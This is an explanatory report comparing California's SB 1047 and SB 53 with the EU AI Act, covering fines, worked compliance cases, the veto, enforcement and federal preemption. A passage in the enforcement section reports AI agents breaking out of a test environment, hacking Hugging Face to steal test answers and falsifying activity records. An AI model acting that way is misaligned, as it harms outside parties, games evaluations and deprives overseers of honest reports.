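- Under the AI Act, breaking the rules on models could cost it up to $300 million, which is 20 times California's first penalty.
- If it engaged in a practice that the Act bans, the maximum would be $700 million.

The gap depends on the company's turnover. If the same developer had a turnover below €500 million, the European maximum would be €15 million, which is close to California's penalty for a first violation and well below its penalty for a repeated one. A young company with an expensive model and little revenue could therefore have faced a larger maximum penalty in California than in Europe for a repeated violation.

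These percentages don't include the damages, punitive damages and court orders that the Attorney General could also have sought under SB 1047. The bill set no cap on damages, so if a model had caused $500 million in damage, compensation could have exceeded the $300 million European fine in this example. The AI Act does not provide for damages, and victims in Europe have to seek them under other laws.

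### Four cases

SB 1047 would not have applied to a small firm that sells CV-screening software but has not trained or heavily fine-tuned a covered model. Under the AI Act, however, the firm's software is high-risk, and the European Commission's *Employment* page lists tools that match and rank job candidates as examples. The firm must manage risks, check its data, write documentation, build in human oversight and assess its own compliance before selling in the EU. The Act originally set these duties to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) deferred them.

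The Act softens the penalties for small firms. Their maximum fine is the lower of the percentage of turnover and the fixed amount, while a large company's is the higher, according to *Article 99*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the penalty rules. With a turnover of €5 million, the CV firm could pay at most €150,000 for breaking the high-risk rules, instead of €15 million.

A second company trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of $40 million. The model is below both of SB 1047's thresholds, so the company would have had no duties as a developer in California. In Europe, the model is at three times the threshold for systemic risk. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will reach the threshold, which can be before training ends, and must meet the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Publishing the model as open source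 would not exempt the company from these duties.

A third company's model uses 2 × 10^26 operations and costs $150 million. Both laws apply in full, and this is the only one of the four cases in which they clearly overlap. The company would have needed to test for severe risks, secure the model and report incidents in both places. California would also have required a yearly audit and a shutdown capability, while Europe also requires a copyright policy and a summary of training content.

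The fourth case is a fine-tune of that last model, using 4 × 10^25 operations and costing $12 million. SB 1047 would have treated the result as a new covered model because the fine-tune exceeds both the compute and cost thresholds. If another firm did the work, that firm would have counted as a developer and needed its own protocol and audits.

Under European law, the outcome depends on who does the fine-tuning. If the original provider does it, the Commission's guidelines treat the result as the same model, and the provider's existing duties continue. Another firm normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Here a third is about 6.7 × 10^25 operations, so the firm stays below the threshold and has no duties as a model provider. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning falls below this threshold.

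The result reverses if the firm does not know how much compute the original model used and cannot estimate it. For a model with systemic risk, the guidelines then replace the limit with a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The fine-tune uses roughly 12 times that much, so the firm becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk. A firm can probably avoid this in many cases, because the guidelines explain how to estimate compute from the hardware or from the model's design. The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission published them only in July 2025. When California's legislature voted, the Act did not specify when a company that modifies a model becomes its provider.

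### Where the bill exceeded the Act

The coalition claimed that "some" mandates went further than Europe's, and the texts support this for five of them: the shutdown capability, the outside audits, the explicit ban on risky releases, the faster and broader incident reports, and the customer checks by cloud companies. The release ban is the weakest example, because Article 55 also requires providers to reduce serious risks. The bill was also stricter on fine-tuning in the ordinary version of the fourth case.

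Some descriptions of the bill also include a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, but lawmakers removed it in August. The EU went further here by having the Commission's AI Office supervise general-purpose models.

There is little support for the idea that SB 1047 was harsher than the AI Act overall. Its stricter duties on developers applied only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Wiener had estimated that the largest models of early 2024 used about 10^25, so the bill would probably have covered no model then on the market. The AI Act was already set to cover many of those models, along with thousands of companies that sell or use AI in sensitive areas.

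### California companies and the European law

The AI Act applies to California companies that sell AI in Europe, regardless of California law. Its scope provision, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, covers anyone who puts AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based. It also covers foreign companies if their systems' output is used in the EU. The law firm Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* notes that an American company whose hiring tool assesses candidates in Europe may therefore be directly subject to the Act.

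A model developer can fall under the Act without selling in Europe itself. If it supplies its model to another American company that builds it into a product for the European market, the guidelines treat the developer as the model's provider. If the developer clearly excludes distribution and use in the EU, the company selling the product becomes the provider instead.

For OpenAI, Google and other large developers with European customers, SB 1047 would mainly have added the duties that went beyond the Act's and a second authority to deal with. A company could have used the same safety tests for both laws, but it would have needed a separate compliance statement for the Attorney General and would have had to judge each incident against two definitions. A developer without European customers would not already have been meeting similar duties, but few companies that spend more than $100 million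 on training a model keep it out of Europe.

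## The veto and what California and the EU did next

On 17 September 2024, twelve days before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom told a conference in San Francisco that he worried about the bill's "chilling effect" on AI development. He said that California dominated the field and "I don't want to lose that", and that signing the wrong bills over a few years could seriously damage the state's competitiveness. This was the opponents' economic argument without the comparison to Europe, which Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024) does not mention.

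*SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) does not mention Europe either. Newsom noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and credited its universities, workforce and intellectual freedom. He objected mainly that the bill regulated models by their cost and size. He wrote that small, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. The bill did not consider whether a system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

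The EU AI Act does consider this, because it sorts most AI by use. Opponents had urged Newsom not to follow Europe, but he rejected the bill partly because it lacked the European law's main organizing idea. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, pointed this out on his blog, thezvi. He wrote that rules based on use would produce an ever-growing list of things businesses must stop an AI from doing, and added, "It looks like the EU AI Act." He quoted a similar warning from Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had opposed SB 1047.

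Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should require safety protocols before a catastrophe happened, but he did not propose a European system of high-risk categories. His criticism of size as a measure also applies to part of the AI Act, which uses a compute threshold for its strictest rules on models. His later decisions do not show a consistent preference for rules based on use. In October 2025 he vetoed SB 7, which would have restricted how employers use automated systems to discipline and fire workers. The legislature passed a new version, SB 947, in 2026. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that the bill would forbid employers to rely only on such a system for those decisions, and that no other state does this.

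Mowshowitz also doubted that Newsom had given his real reason, since Newsom would have been even less likely to sign a broader bill. Newsom's remarks on 17 September support that doubt, because if he was worried about a chilling effect, he would hardly want to extend the same duties to small developers.

### SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that a group of researchers would help him develop new rules. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed the bill (Brice 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*). In 2025 the group recommended an approach it called "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose enough for the government to check them. On 9 July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener announced that he had rewritten a smaller bill, SB 53, around that advice (*Senator Wiener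 Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 53 keeps the compute threshold that Newsom had criticized. The enacted text, reprinted in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning by the same developer. It sets no minimum training cost, but its heavier duties apply only to "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. This answers part of the investors' complaint about start-ups. A young company that had raised $2 billion but earned little would have only the lighter duties under SB 53, whereas SB 1047 would have imposed all of its duties once the company spent over $100 million on computing power for a large enough model.

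Every developer above the compute threshold must publish basic information about a new model and report critical safety incidents. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish safety staff who report serious dangers. A large developer must also publish a safety framework and follow it, summarize its risk assessments when it releases a model, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using its models internally. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Only large developers face penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

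An analysis for the California Assembly's privacy committee noted that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. Developers have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, and then keep to what they published. Wiener gave up most of the provisions that had gone further:

- the duty to take reasonable care, and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm
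- the ability to shut a model down
- yearly outside audits
- identity checks by cloud companies
- penalties tied to the cost of training, and the Attorney General's power under the bill to seek damages

Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the law's weakening to technology industry lobbying. SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in one respect, because the Attorney General can seek a penalty when a large developer fails to publish a required document or breaks its own framework, even if nobody has been harmed. SB 1047 required harm or an imminent threat.

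The EU's duties for the most capable general-purpose models had applied for almost two months when Newsom signed SB 53. They remain considerably heavier.

| | SB 53 | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | 10^25 operations, whatever the revenue |
| Managing risk | Publish a framework and follow it | Assess and reduce systemic risks |
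| Who sees the safety plan | The public, with redactions | Mainly the Commission's AI Office |
| Outside evaluators | Developer describes how it uses them | Expected by the code of practice, with exceptions |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| Copyright and training data | Nothing | Copyright policy and public summary |
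| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company with a turnover of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million in the EU, which is 300 times California's penalty for one violation. California is stricter in one area, because it requires developers to publish safety frameworks that the EU mostly lets them send to the regulator in confidence.

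Thierer's warnings to Congress concerned state AI laws in general, but OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 specifically and presented European rules as an alternative to it. In a public letter to Newsom in August 2025, the company proposed that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. This offer suggests that OpenAI did not expect European rules to ruin its business. The company said it was worried about duplication and the burden on small firms. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes it as writing, "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." The final law adopted a narrower version of the proposal. If the state designates an equivalent federal standard, developers may follow it to meet the incident-reporting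 rules, but they may not use European standards for this purpose.

### Europe's code of practice and its delays

The European Commission published the code of practice for general-purpose AI on 10 July 2025, the day after Wiener announced his new version of SB 53. The voluntary code explains how developers can meet the AI Act's duties on transparency, copyright and safety. Companies that do not sign it must show another way that they comply.

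Most of California's leading developers signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accepted only the chapter on safety and security, the part closest to SB 1047. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code went beyond the Act. The Act applies to companies whether or not they signed the code, so Meta is still bound by it.

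The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, though models already on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties with fines on 2 August 2026. By December 2026 it had held that power for four months, too short a time to judge what enforcement will cost developers.

The EU has meanwhile postponed the Act's rules on high-risk uses. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the "Digital Omnibus", a package to simplify EU technology laws, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. The package would delay the rules for listed uses such as hiring and credit from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. The postponement became law in 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Draghi, whose 2024 report had criticized the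 compute threshold, had called for a pause in the high-risk rules in September 2025.

The delay gives critics of the AI Act some support, since the EU itself concluded that businesses could not meet part of the law on time. But SB 1047 contained no rules like the delayed ones, and the EU's duties for the most capable models started on schedule.

### Compliance and enforcement in California

There is little public evidence so far of SB 53's effects. Companies send their incident reports and internal risk summaries through a confidential channel, which the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) describes in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, and the law exempts both from public-records requests. Cal OES does not have to publish its first anonymized incident report until January 2027. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee,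 said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", the San Francisco news site Mission Local reported.

The committee held that hearing because of an attack in July 2026. AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. They were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 700 agents took part, and some falsified records of their activity. A state official told the committee that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

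Three of the law's four categories of critical safety incident require a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophe, and the attack caused none of these. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It excludes tests designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI was testing hacking skill, not deception, so the incident was arguably reportable, but the state read the law otherwise. Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the attack, which is plausible because the bill defined an incident more broadly. It is much harder to say whether the bill's audits and shutdown duty would have prevented the attack.

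California then turned to older laws when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law in its heading, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part, because an unfair-competition claim can rest on the breach of another law. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment and misled the public about its precautions. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified, according to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*. The case shows that even without SB 1047, a developer in California faced legal risk for unsafe testing, though under less specific rules.

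The attack also revived some of the provisions Newsom had vetoed. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), Newsom ordered state agencies on 18 September 2026 to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent checks, "kill switches" and wider incident reporting. Two new laws create a voluntary scheme for state-approved auditors and a register of people who audit AI, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor.

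OpenAI also changed its position. In August 2026 it asked California to add requirements to SB 53 for monitoring models during training and for stronger cybersecurity. Darren Kimura, who heads a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules might be needed but could also protect OpenAI by raising costs for smaller rivals. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Such precautions can slow a developer down, as SB 1047's opponents argued, but OpenAI adopted these after an attack by its own models.

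### Federal attempts to override state laws

Federal action could still make SB 53 unenforceable. In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. His order singled out only Colorado's law, which deals with algorithmic discrimination and is closer to the AI Act's high-risk rules than SB 53 is. The Federal Communications Commission also opened an inquiry into overriding state AI laws, which California Attorney General Bonta opposed (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*).

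A bill in Congress would be a more direct threat. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording seems to cover SB 53. In exchange, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks under federal law. A Senate draft went further. It would override state laws, give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The duty of care and the blocking power are both close to the parts of SB 1047 that Wiener had dropped. Congress had passed no such law by mid-November 2026, and SB 53 remained in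 force.

New York and Illinois have since followed California, becoming the second and third states with laws on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A developer could no longer avoid such rules by moving to either state.

### Investment and departures

California's AI industry grew after the veto. When Newsom signed SB 53, his office said that Bay Area companies had received more than half of the world's venture capital for AI in 2024. The start-up tracker Crunchbase put worldwide investment in AI companies at about $202 billion in 2025, of which about $122 billion, or 60%, went to the Bay Area. OpenAI, which had warned in 2024 that SB 1047 could drive businesses out of the state, still has its headquarters in San Francisco, as does Anthropic.

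This growth does not show whether the forecast about SB 1047 was right or whether the veto saved the industry. Opponents based the forecast on provisions that SB 53 lacks, above all the liability for harm, the audits and the shutdown duty. Nobody can observe how much investors would have put into California under SB 1047, and a few very large funding rounds, such as OpenAI's, make up much of the total. The 2025 figures also predate SB 53 taking effect, so at most they reflect investors' expectations of it.

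The same companies have been subject to the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, and investors kept funding them. This is some evidence that safety duties for the largest models are compatible with rapid growth. It is little evidence about whether companies would leave California, because the Act applies to any developer that sells in Europe, and moving to Texas would not exempt them. Whether SB 1047 would have driven companies out of the state depends on whether they could have escaped the bill by moving, which Wiener and a16z never settled.
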